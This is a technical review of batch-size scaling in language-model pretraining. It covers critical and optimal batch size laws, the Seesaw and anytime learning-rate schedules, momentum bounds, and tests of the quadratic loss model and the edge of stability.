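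$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B} \qquad\qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{g^\top H g}$$

Here $\Delta L_{\max}$ is the loss reduction from a noise-free gradient, and $B_{\text{noise}}$ is the gradient noise scale. Suppose the noise scale is 1,000 examples. A batch of 100 gives 9% of the maximum reduction and a batch of 200 gives 17%, so doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. A batch of 10,000 gives 91%, and doubling it raises this only to 95%.

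Computing the Hessian takes a lot of compute, so people usually measure $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|g|^2$ instead. This equals the Hessian-based measure if the loss curves equally in all directions. When many chips share a batch, measuring it takes almost no extra compute, because it only requires comparing the size of each chip's gradient with the size of their average.

For a whole run, let $S$ be the steps and $D$ the examples needed to reach some target loss, and $S_{\min}$ and $D_{\min}$ the smallest possible values of each. The OpenAI team found that

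$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{D}{D_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

Since $D = BS$, this is the same as $S = S_{\min} + D_{\min}/B$. The team defined the critical batch size as $D_{\min}/S_{\min}$. At that size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. On tasks from digit recognition to the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. The noise scale rose as the loss fell, and it was higher for better models mainly because they reached lower losses.

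OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) described larger batches, which can speed up training, as "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems", and took the findings as evidence that training can become a systematic discipline.

### The Harvard measurements

Developers usually increase model size and data together, so it was unclear which of the two raises the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They measured their 20% threshold from $B_{\text{opt}}$, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a given model and amount of data $D$. If the number of steps fell in proportion to batch size, a larger batch $B$ would reach the same loss in $D/B$ steps. The critical batch size $B^*$ is the largest batch size that needs at most 20% more steps than this, and so at most 20% more data.

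To find it, they fitted the number of steps $Y$ with $Y = a + b/B$, which has the same form as OpenAI's formula. The constant $a$ is the number of steps that remains however large the batch, and $b$ is the data that a very small batch would need. The total data is $BY = aB + b$. Setting this to 1.2 times its value at $B_{\text{opt}}$ gives

$$aB^* + b = 1.2\,(aB_{\text{opt}} + b) \quad\Rightarrow\quad B^* = \frac{b}{5a} + 1.2\,B_{\text{opt}}$$

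For the model with 302 million parameters, $a$ is about 2,095 and $b$ about 11.4 million sequences. The researchers set $B_{\text{opt}}$ to 256 sequences throughout, so $B^*$ is 1,394 sequences, or 714,000 tokens. According to the fit, the run takes 46,600 steps at a batch size of 256 sequences and 10,300 at the critical batch size. The larger batch therefore needs 22% as many steps but 20% more data. OpenAI's definition, $b/a$, would give about 5,400 sequences for the same curve, so a critical batch size is hard to interpret without its definition.

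The researchers trained five models with Adam on C4, using sequences of 512 tokens and batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences. Each model's target was the loss it reached with batches of 256 sequences after about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers could not know in advance when a run would reach its target, so they could not easily plan a falling learning rate. They instead kept the rate constant and evaluated a running average of the weights, which smooths out noise much as a falling rate would. In their comparison, this did about as well as a cosine schedule.

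Poor tuning could have distorted the results, because settings that suit only one batch size would make other batch sizes look wasteful. The team chose the learning rate, momentum and warm-up length on a 151-million-parameter model, then retuned $\beta_2$ and the averaging rate for every combination of model and batch size. Tuning made a large difference: in one set of runs with the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the best setting reached the target over 5,000 steps sooner than the second best.

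| Parameters | Tokens for target loss | Critical batch, sequences | Critical batch, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 1.7 billion | 745 | 0.38 million |
| 151 million | 3.1 billion | 955 | 0.49 million |
| 302 million | 6.1 billion | 1,394 | 0.71 million |
| 604 million | 12.3 billion | 1,888 | 0.97 million |
| 1.2 billion | 24.6 billion | 2,533 | 1.30 million |

With $N$ for the number of parameters in millions and $B^*$ in sequences, the fit is

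$$B^* = 93.20\,N^{0.47}$$

For a model with 1 billion parameters, this gives a critical batch size of about 2,400 sequences, or 1.2 million tokens. Doubling both the model size and the training data raises it by 39%.

The team then kept the data fixed at 3.07 billion tokens and varied only the model:

$$B^* = 621.3\,N^{0.087}$$

Now doubling the model raises the critical batch size by only 6%. In a third set of runs, the researchers trained the 302-million-parameter model on between 0.28 and 4 times its usual data and obtained $B^* = 22.91\,D^{0.47}$, with $D$ in millions of tokens. (The paper gives the unit as billions, but its forecasts only work with millions.) Nearly all of the growth therefore comes from data. Making a model deeper had the same effect as making it wider, and sequence lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens gave similar curves. Converting between sequences and tokens still requires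 some caution. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) notes that tokens in one sequence are not independent samples, which makes the effective batch size ambiguous.

Under this law, if a developer increases the batch size in line with the critical size, the number of steps grows only as $D^{0.53}$. Ten times the data then takes 3.4 times as many steps rather than ten times, provided the developer has about three times as many chips. In a summary for the Kempner Institute's website, Zhang and colleagues pointed to forecasts that communication delays between chips will increasingly limit large runs, and suggested larger batches as a way around these delays.

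The exponent is not certain to two decimal places. If data and model size acted as separate power laws, increasing both together should give an exponent of 0.47 + 0.087, or about 0.56, but the measured value was 0.47. The exponent also depends on the assumed $B_{\text{opt}}$, which adds 307 sequences to every estimate. That is 41% of the total for the smallest model and 12% for the largest. Without it, the same five fits give an exponent of about 0.6. The 20% threshold seems to matter less, since Zhang and colleagues report data exponents of 0.48 for a 10% threshold and 0.44 for 50%.

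### Two theoretical arguments

The argument about model size concerns very wide networks. Under some rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates, such as the maximal update parameterization, training approaches a fixed limit as layers get wider. Any two sufficiently wide networks trained with the same batch size, learning-rate schedule, data order and number of steps then reach nearly the same loss. If this holds at every batch size, the two networks need nearly the same number of steps to reach a given loss at each batch size, so they have nearly the same critical batch size.

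The proof uses little more than the definition of a limit, and it doesn't establish how wide a model must be for the result to hold. Zhang and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that one width suffices for all batch sizes. Their models are probably some way from the limit, because larger models generally still reach lower losses on the same data. The theorem makes it plausible that model size has a weak effect, but it cannot show that the effect should already be weak at 302 million parameters.

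For data, they analyzed linear regression trained with SGD. The inputs vary along many directions, with variance $i^{-p}$ along direction $i$, and that direction contributes $i^{-q}$ to the initial error. Training makes one pass over $D$ noisy examples at a constant learning rate, and the result is the average of the weights along the way. Let $x = D\eta/B$, the number of steps times the learning rate. When $p < q < 2p+1$, the error above the unavoidable minimum is, up to constant factors,

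$$x^{-(q-1)/p} + \frac{x^{1/p}}{D}$$

The first term is what the model has not yet learned, which falls as training goes further. The second comes from fitting noise in the examples, and it grows with $x$ but shrinks with more data. The total is smallest, again up to constant factors, when the terms are equal, at $x = D^{p/q}$. A run can reach this value with small batches and a low learning rate, or with larger batches and a higher rate, and the error is about the same. But training becomes unstable above a certain learning rate. Setting $\eta$ to that limit gives the largest batch that costs nothing:

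$$B^* \propto D^{\,1-p/q}$$

For instance, $p = 1.5$ and $q = 2.8$ give an exponent of 0.46. Other values give exponents from 0 to 2/3, although the paper's informal summary puts the upper limit at 1/2. When $q \le p$, unlearned signal dominates the error and the best batch size is 1. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate $p$ and $q$ for language, so the theorem gives a reason for the critical batch size to grow with data but does not predict the exponent of 0.47. It also assumes a linear model, Gaussian inputs and SGD, while the experiments used transformers, text and Adam.

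The critical batch size depends on the optimizer. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) found much larger critical batch sizes for Adam and K-FAC than for SGD. SOAP and Muon further extend the range of batch sizes that don't waste data.

### Measuring the limit during a run

The Harvard experiments give one figure for a whole run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured how the limit changes during training. They took checkpoints of the institute's open models OLMo 1B and 7B and continued training from each with several batch sizes. When they multiplied the batch by $k$, they multiplied the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$. After 2 billion tokens, they picked the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss for every smaller batch.

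The limit on batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models looked alike, which supports the Harvard finding that model size has little effect on the limit. The team then trained OLMo 1B on 608 billion tokens, doubling the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. In a final stage of 50 billion tokens, they lowered the learning rate to zero.

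| Batch, in sequences | Steps saved | Loss after pretraining | Loss after final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024 growing to 4,096 | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The growing batch took 43% fewer steps than the small one and ended with a slightly lower loss, though the small batch did a little better on the answers to benchmark questions. The fixed large batch took 75% fewer steps, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher than the small batch's. With one run of each kind, this is weak evidence that exceeding the critical size early in training does much harm. Seesaw, which relies on an idea similar to the growing batch, works only below the critical size.

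The tolerance of 0.01 is also loose late in training. A refitted Chinchilla law, which Schaipp (2026) quotes in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, implies that after 500 billion tokens, training on another 2 billion lowers the loss by less than 0.0002. A branch that learned nothing from those 2 billion tokens would therefore pass the test. This means the method can hardly detect batches that waste data late in a run, though it can detect ones that disrupt training.

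This probably explains part of a dispute over the noise scale. Merrill and colleagues found that it underestimated their measured limit by several orders of magnitude, and concluded that it is unreliable for language models. They noted that its derivation assumes SGD and that the simple version also assumes equal curvature in all directions. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, compared the noise scale with the Harvard 20% definition in 433 training runs. It was again too low for language models, but not by orders of magnitude, and it was too high for image classification. They suggested that Merrill and colleagues had measured something closer to a "maximum stable batch size", the largest batch that does not break training. They also found that well-tuned models of different sizes have similar noise scales at the same loss, so a small model could still help choose the batch size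 for a large one. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, address the SGD assumption by redefining the noise scale for other types of optimizer.

Other evidence suggests the Harvard law may set the limit on batch size too low for some newer training methods. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens in which the best loss stayed within 0.001 for batches of 256,000 to 1 million tokens and within 0.004 at 2 million. By the refitted Chinchilla law, making up a difference of 0.004 would take roughly 2.5% more data. The Harvard law puts the 20% threshold for this much data at only about 0.9 million tokens.

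For long runs, the shape of the curve matters more. If the limit within a run grew as the square root of the tokens seen so far, its average over the run would grow as the square root of the run's total tokens, which would match the Harvard exponent. Merrill and colleagues made this argument but were unsure that their own measurements fit it, since the limit they observed levels off. The Harvard law has no ceiling. It would pass 17 million tokens per batch between 5 and 6 trillion tokens of data, over 200 times the largest budget in the table of Harvard results.

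### Critical and optimal batch sizes

OpenAI's formula implies that smaller batches always use less data, so the most data-efficient batch would be a single example. Zhang and colleagues' fit has the same property, which is why they had to set $B_{\text{opt}}$ separately. But with AdamW, very small batches often do worse than moderate ones, so several groups have studied the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data.

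Schaipp proposed a law that covers both. With $B$ in tokens and $S$ for the number of steps, the loss is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{P}{B^{\beta}} + \frac{Q}{S^{\gamma}}$$

For a fixed amount of data $D = BS$, a larger batch shrinks the third term but raises the fourth because it leaves fewer steps. Setting the derivative to zero gives an optimal batch proportional to $D^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$. Schaipp fitted the law to 246 combinations of model, batch and steps from an existing dataset and got an exponent of 0.566. At 20 billion tokens, the optimal batch is about 450,000 tokens, while the Harvard law gives a critical batch size of 1.2 million.

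Schaipp also put the settings of the Harvard experiments into the fitted law and recovered their pattern, in which the number of steps needed at each batch size hardly changed with model size but changed a lot with the amount of data. This is only partial confirmation, because the law adds the effect of model size as a separate term and so assumes that the optimal batch size doesn't depend on model size. Another weakness is that the fit puts $L_0$ at about zero, which implies that a large enough model could predict text perfectly.

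In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the optimal batch size depends on model size. They trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and found that model size had a small but statistically significant effect. They fitted their law without the largest model, and it predicted that model's optimal batch size with an average error of 10% against smoothed measurements.

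| Work | Quantity | Exponent for data | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical batch, 20% more data | 0.47 | 0.087 |
| Schaipp | Optimal batch | 0.566 | 0, by assumption |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | Optimal batch | 0.460 | 0.145 |

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, argue that the concept of a critical batch size fails under warmup-stable-decay, a schedule that many developers now use. It holds the learning rate constant for most of a run and lowers it only at the end. They found that the loss curves for different batch sizes cross during the constant phase. At first the smaller batch needs less data to reach a given loss, but below a certain loss the larger batch needs less, which OpenAI's formula rules out. In their simplified model, a step lowers the loss only if the batch is larger than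 $\eta B_{\text{noise}}/2$. The noise scale $B_{\text{noise}}$ rises during training, so small batches eventually stop lowering the loss.

But all of those runs used the same learning rate for every batch size, whereas OpenAI's formula assumes the best rate for each. Small batches need lower rates, and with proper tuning the small-batch runs would probably have stalled later or not at all. The Harvard runs also used a constant rate, but averaging the weights removed much of the noise. Zhou and colleagues have better evidence for increasing the batch size during training. On a Qwen3 model, raising it from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a lower loss than keeping it at 4 million, although the benefit nearly disappeared with weaker weight decay.

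Schaipp lists earlier laws in which the optimal batch size grows as a power of the amount of data. Their exponents range from 0.383, from Bergsma and colleagues, to 0.688, derived from figures published by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The difference matters little near the tested sizes, since Schaipp estimates that any batch size within a roughly fourfold range around the optimum wastes at most 5% of compute. But if the data grew a hundredfold, the optimal batch would grow sixfold under the lowest exponent and 24-fold under the highest, a difference as wide as that entire fourfold range.

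## Can a simple quadratic model predict how pretraining will go?

Much of the theory behind the Harvard training methods approximates a network's loss surface as a quadratic bowl. In this model, researchers can calculate how training will go for any learning rate and batch size. Real loss surfaces are far more complicated, but rules derived from this approximation have worked on language models of up to 600 million parameters. In 2026, several groups tested how closely the quadratic model matches real training and reached partly conflicting conclusions.

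### One bowl, many directions

A bowl in many dimensions is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Take the eigenvectors of its Hessian as axes. Let $e_i$ be the distance from the lowest point along axis $i$, and let the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ be the steepness along it. The loss is

$$L = L_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,e_i^2$$

The gradient along axis $i$ is $\lambda_i e_i$, so one SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

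$$e_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda_i)\,e_i - \eta\,\xi_i$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the noise from using a batch of size $B$, with variance $s_i/B$. The equation involves only one axis, so researchers can solve it for each axis separately. With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance shrinks by 10% per step along an axis of steepness 1, but by only 0.1% along an axis of steepness 0.01. Halving the distance takes 7 steps on the steep axis and 693 on the flat one.

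After $t$ steps from a starting distance $e_{i,0}$, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}[e_i^2] = (1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t}\,e_{i,0}^2 + \frac{\eta^2 s_i}{B}\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}$$

The first term is the initial error that training has not yet removed, and a higher learning rate shrinks it faster. The second term comes from noise and levels off at about $\eta s_i/(2\lambda_i B)$, so the loss due to noise is then proportional to $\eta/B$. A high learning rate therefore helps early in training and hurts at the end, which is why developers lower it as training proceeds.

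The Harvard proofs use linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic. The noise also depends on the remaining error, which weakly links the directions, but the mathematics is still manageable.

### Seesaw

Developers can reduce $\eta/B$ by enlarging the batch instead of lowering the learning rate. One SGD step at rate $\eta$ and batch size $2B$ uses the same data as two steps at rate $\eta/2$ and batch size $B$. To a first approximation, it also moves the weights equally far with equal noise, so enlarging the batch halves the number of steps. In *Seesaw*, Meterez and colleagues proved that, on noisy linear regression, a schedule that doubles the batch ends with the same error as one that halves the rate, up to a constant factor.

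Adam needs a different rule because it divides the gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{B}$, so Adam behaves like SGD with a learning rate proportional to $\eta\sqrt{B}$. Doubling the batch raises this effective rate by a factor of √2, and dividing $\eta$ by √2 cancels the increase. The Seesaw rule therefore divides the learning rate by √2 and doubles the batch wherever the standard schedule would halve the learning rate.

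More generally, if a schedule divides the learning rate by $\alpha$ and multiplies the batch size by $\beta$, every pair with $\alpha\sqrt{\beta} = 2$ should match halving the learning rate. But if $\alpha$ is less than $\sqrt{\beta}$, the effective rate rises at every change until training diverges. Seesaw, with $\alpha = \sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 2$, is the most aggressive pair that avoids this. In tests on a 150-million-parameter model, more aggressive pairs did tend to end at a worse loss.

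The largest possible saving follows from the shape of the schedule. Suppose a standard run takes $T$ steps and lowers its rate as $\eta_0\cos(\pi t/2T)$. Seesaw multiplies the batch by whatever factor the standard schedule divides the rate by, so the batch has grown by $1/\cos(\pi t/2T)$ when the standard run would be at step $t$. The data for one standard step then takes only $\cos(\pi t/2T)$ of a Seesaw step. Adding these up gives

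$$\int_0^T \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right)dt = \frac{2T}{\pi} \approx 0.64\,T$$

The saving is therefore $1 - 2/\pi$, or about 36% of the steps. In general, it is one minus the ratio of the average learning rate to the peak. Another common cosine schedule flattens out at both ends and falls to zero, so its average is half its peak and the saving would be 50% by the same argument.

How much clock time Seesaw saves also depends on having spare chips. The standard learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak after 94% of the data, and by then Seesaw's batch is ten times its original size. A developer who can't put ten times as many chips on the run at that point will save less time.

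Meterez and colleagues trained three models on about 20 tokens per parameter. They ran both schedules at the learning rate that worked best for cosine, which if anything favored cosine. The table gives final losses by starting batch size, in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Schedule | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | Cosine | 3.0282 | 3.0353 | 3.0696 | 3.1214 |
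| 150 million | Seesaw | 3.0208 | 3.0346 | 3.0687 | 3.1318 |
| 300 million | Cosine | 2.8531 | 2.8591 | 2.8696 | 2.9369 |
| 300 million | Seesaw | 2.8452 | 2.8561 | 2.8700 | 2.9490 |
| 600 million | Cosine | – | 2.6904 | 2.6988 | 2.7128 |
| 600 million | Seesaw | – | 2.6883 | 2.6944 | 2.7132 |

The researchers estimated the critical batch sizes of the three models at about 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences. Up to those sizes, Seesaw matched or slightly beat cosine and reduced the number of steps by nearly the theoretical limit. The match with cosine is closer than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem's constant factor could have allowed a large difference. Adding tuned weight decay to the smallest model did not change the result.

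Seesaw did worse above the critical batch size. At 1,024 sequences, its loss was 0.010 higher on the smallest model and 0.012 higher on the middle one, and the gap on the smallest model widened as the team raised the starting batch to 8,192. Batches this large leave so little noise in the gradient that its typical magnitude no longer depends on batch size, so the √2 rule is no longer justified. The SGD rule, which keeps the learning rate constant while the batch grows, did even worse.

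A one-dimensional example shows why every batch schedule may fail there. Suppose the gradient has no noise and the optimizer normalizes it, so every step has length 0.1. A weight 0.03 above the minimum jumps to 0.07 below it, then back, and keeps alternating. A larger batch changes nothing because there is no noise to remove, so the weight can get closer only if the step is shorter.

### Training without a fixed end

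With a cosine schedule, the developer must choose the length of a run in advance. If the run stops early, the learning rate is still too high, and if more data arrives after the end, the rate is already near zero. In the quadratic model, weight averaging is another way to remove noise, and the Harvard experiments on the critical batch size also used it.

In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez and colleagues looked for learning-rate schedules that work at any stopping point. They analyzed linear regression with steepness falling as $i^{-p}$ and initial error as $i^{-q}$, as in the theory of the critical batch size. For $1 < p < q \le 2p$, they proved that lowering the learning rate as $t^{-(1-p/q)}$ and averaging the weights gives the best possible rate of improvement, up to logarithmic factors. The critical batch size grows with data by the same exponent, $1 - p/q$, because in both cases $\eta/B$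 has to fall with that exponent as training gets longer.

Nobody knows $p$ and $q$ for language in advance, so the team tested two simple schedules. One kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up. The other lowered it roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, using

$$\eta_t = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{t+\alpha}}$$

The offset $\alpha$ delays the decline in the learning rate. In the main comparison, $\alpha$ was 51,200 steps, and the rate was still a third of its peak after 400,000 steps. Runs with both schedules used a running average of the weights with a half-life of 4% of the steps taken so far.

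The researchers trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 32 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data and a 300-million-parameter model on up to 16 times, or about 106 billion tokens each. They also trained and tuned a separate cosine run each time the training length doubled. They chose settings for the new schedules at 4 times the Chinchilla budget and kept them for the rest of the run. On the smaller model, the loss with the constant rate was never more than 0.0051 above that of the best cosine run, and the loss with the $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule was never more than 0.0041 above it. On the larger model, both schedules beat cosine at every length from 4 times the Chinchilla budget onwards.

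Anytime schedules save little compute for a developer who knows how long a run will last. But a developer who wants results at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the basic budget would need 63 units of compute to train six separate cosine models, while a single anytime run passes all six points in 32 units. The schedules could also suit a developer who keeps training an existing model on new data. The tests used AdamW without weight decay, so it is unclear how well the schedules work in a more typical setup.

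The quadratic model predicts that with very large batches, lowering the learning rate should bring little benefit, because there is little noise, and should slow progress in flat directions. The team also tested this prediction. At 4,096 sequences per batch, the constant rate with averaging beat cosine in nearly all comparisons, and it also beat the $1/\sqrt{t}$ schedule. Averaging also cancels much of the jumping back and forth across a minimum, so this result does not contradict the failure of Seesaw at such batch sizes.

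### What momentum saves

The quadratic model also gives limits on what an optimizer can achieve. *Compute Efficiency and Serial Runtime Tradeoffs for Stochastic Momentum Methods* (Morwani, Meterez and colleagues, 2026) studies heavy-ball momentum, the ordinary running average of gradients. Let $\kappa$ be the steepness of the steepest direction divided by that of the flattest. A classical result is that, with exact gradients, momentum cuts the number of steps from order $\kappa$ to order $\sqrt{\kappa}$.

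Batch noise changes this. The team proved that on linear regression, momentum reduces total compute by at most a constant factor compared with well-tuned SGD, whatever the batch size. But it lets the batch grow up to $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times larger before compute is wasted. If $\kappa$ is 10,000, SGD needs on the order of 10,000 steps however large the batch, while momentum can need only about 100 with batches 100 times larger. Momentum therefore shortens training for a developer with enough chips, but doesn't save compute. This fits earlier experiments in which momentum helped with large batches and made little difference with small ones.

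These are lower bounds, so they rule out better performance without proving that momentum reaches the limit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, calculated how the error changes throughout training on a related regression problem and also found that heavy-ball momentum raises the critical batch size. In their analysis, Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, improved on this by using data more efficiently at large batch sizes.

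### Fitting bowls to a real model

Success with schedules is only indirect evidence for the quadratic model. In July 2026, Meterez, Nair and colleagues tested the model more directly in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* by comparing real training with training on local approximations. They trained a 150-million-parameter transformer on 3 billion tokens with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and saved a checkpoint after every 10% of the run.

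At each checkpoint, the researchers built two approximations of the training problem using Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. The first made the network's outputs a linear function of its weights but kept the usual loss. The second also replaced the loss with a bowl-shaped quadratic whose curvature was the Gauss-Newton matrix. They continued training on each approximation for another 10% of the data, with the same learning-rate schedule and optimizer state as the original run, then put the resulting weights back into the real network and measured its loss.

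The table shows the share of the full run for which each approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10%. Each test covered 10% of the full run, so the highest possible share is 10%.

| Batch | Approximation | From 20% | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Bowl | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linear network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
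| 64 | Bowl | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linear network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Bowl | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 10.0 |

In the first half of training, a quadratic approximation was accurate for less than 2% of the run, and often for no measurable time. Near the end, it was accurate for most or all of the test, probably partly because the cosine schedule had lowered the learning rate by then, so the weights moved less and stayed where the approximation holds. Meterez and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations tracked real training very poorly when they repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate. Each approximation also requires a checkpoint from the real run, so a series of them can describe training piece by piece but cannot forecast the whole run from its start.

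The team then measured the shape of the bowls. The Hessian of this model has 2.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> entries, too many to store, but a computer can multiply it by a vector without storing the whole matrix. From 1,200 such multiplications, the researchers estimated eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest. Each set of results occupied 750 gigabytes across 16 chips.

With small and medium batches, the Gauss-Newton matrix had roughly as many large eigenvalues as the model's vocabulary had tokens (8,192), and these came mostly from the output layer. The remaining eigenvalues fell as about $i^{-0.96}$, where $i$ is the eigenvalue's rank. This tail had the same shape at every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling. The spectrum hardly changed in the second half of training, so a theorist can treat it as roughly fixed for that period.

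Another measurement fits the theory less well. The remaining loss along the $i$-th direction fell only as $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.6}$, whereas power-law theories commonly assume an exponent above 1. The anytime theorem requires $q > p > 1$. The comparison isn't exact, because the theorem concerns the initial error and the measurements come from later checkpoints. Still, the anytime schedules seem to work under conditions their proof does not cover.

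### The edge of stability

In a bowl, each noise-free step multiplies the error along an axis by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$. If $\eta\lambda_i$ is above 2, this factor is below −1, and the weight jumps across the minimum to a point farther away each time. Gradient descent is therefore stable only if

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when a network uses all its data at every training step, the largest eigenvalue grows to about the limit of $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. A quadratic bowl cannot explain it, because the bowl's curvature never changes and any learning rate above the limit makes the loss explode. In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move, which can make training stable again.

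Noise adds another limit, because curvature differs between batches. Suppose half of all batches multiply the error by 0 and the other half by −2. The squared error, averaged over runs, then doubles at every step, even though almost every run soon reaches zero error. With small batches, this noise makes stability depend mainly on the ratio $\eta/B$.

To find out how close language models come to these limits, Meterez and colleagues ran SGD on quadratic models built from the language models' checkpoints, with Adam's scale factors frozen. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by factors from 1/4 to 4 and counted how many of ten runs exploded. Runs at half the original learning rate were always stable, but some at the original rate exploded. They concluded that most of training happens within a factor of two of the limit. Noise set the limit at batch sizes of 1 and 64, and average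 curvature set it at 1,024. The test excluded the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature. When those were included, nearly every setting exploded.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, reached different conclusions on some of these points in October. The team, from Berkeley, Tsinghua and ByteDance, examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters. They used the full Hessian, which has negative eigenvalues. In the directions with negative eigenvalues, the loss surface curves downwards like the top of a hill. Each step in the quadratic model multiplies the error there by $1 + \eta|\lambda_i|$, so the error grows at any learning rate, although the real network trains normally.

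Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity, because the negative curvature is small but enough to ruin the approximation. After warm-up, it is at most a tenth of the largest positive curvature. For plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, negative curvature of that size would multiply the error by 1.2 at each step, or by about 9,000 over 50 steps. The team found the edge of convexity throughout pretraining.

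The Harvard quadratic models avoid this problem because the Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The two results are compatible, since a full second-order expansion fails but one without the negative curvature works late in training. Meterez and colleagues left the negative curvature for future study. The papers disagree about how large it is. After Adam's rescaling, the Harvard team found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and larger at 1,024. They suspect the cause is neurons that almost never activate, for which Adam's scale factors become extreme.

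The other disagreement concerns small batches. After correcting for negative curvature, Cai and colleagues found the edge of stability in many runs, but not below a certain batch size. Across five datasets, this threshold was higher where the critical batch size was higher. Responding to an earlier version of the work, Meterez and colleagues objected that its simulations ran for at most 50 steps, which with small batches is too little data for a slow, noise-driven explosion to appear. Their own tests ran for 10% of the training run, or about 290,000 steps at a batch size of 1.

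This is a good objection, and the October simulations still have a fixed number of steps. But the Harvard definition is also looser. Cai and colleagues put the threshold where a 10% increase in the learning rate makes training on the bowl diverge, while the Harvard researchers changed the rate only by factors of two. A small-batch run could be within a factor of two of the edge and still fail the stricter 10% test.

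Both groups found that training moves away from the edge of stability when the learning rate falls. The quadratic models were most accurate late in training, as the rate fell. They did poorly with a constant rate, which Meterez and colleagues suspect is related to the edge of stability. So the evidence supports the quadratic model much more for late training with a falling rate than for the rest of training.

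### Forecasting larger runs

A group in Toronto used a bowl differently. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, did not measure the curvature of any network. They fitted an imaginary bowl to the final losses of small training runs, then used it to predict larger ones. For a model with $N$ parameters trained for $K$ steps at batch size $B$, the predicted loss is

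$$L = L_0 + \sum_{n>N} c_n + \sum_{n\le N} c_n(1-\eta\lambda_n)^{2K} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n\le N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta^2\lambda_n r_n(1-\eta\lambda_n)^{2K-2k}$$

Here $c_n$ is the initial loss along direction $n$, $\lambda_n$ is that direction's steepness, and $r_n$ is the size of its noise, each a power law in $n$. The first term, $L_0$, is the unavoidable loss. The remaining terms are the loss from directions the model is too small to use, from directions it has not finished learning, and from noise. The formula has seven adjustable numbers, and an eighth corrects for the way normalization layers lower the effective learning rate as weights grow.

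Li and Maddison fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations and tested it on runs with up to about 1,000 times as much compute. The largest test run used 20 times the compute of the 150-million-parameter run described at the start. They compared the formula with the standard Chinchilla formula, which uses only model size and data. The errors below are averages on a scale based on the logarithm of the loss, in units of 10<sup>−5</sup>.

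| Runs | Chinchilla formula | Quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|
| Small runs used for fitting | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Larger runs, varying model size | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Larger runs, varying batch size | 9.8 | 5.6 |

The quadratic formula fitted the small runs less closely but predicted the large ones better, so its extra adjustable parameters did not lead to overfitting. The two formulas predicted about equally well up to about 20 times the compute of the small runs. On a second family of models, where the compute gap was only sixfold, the quadratic formula was slightly better.

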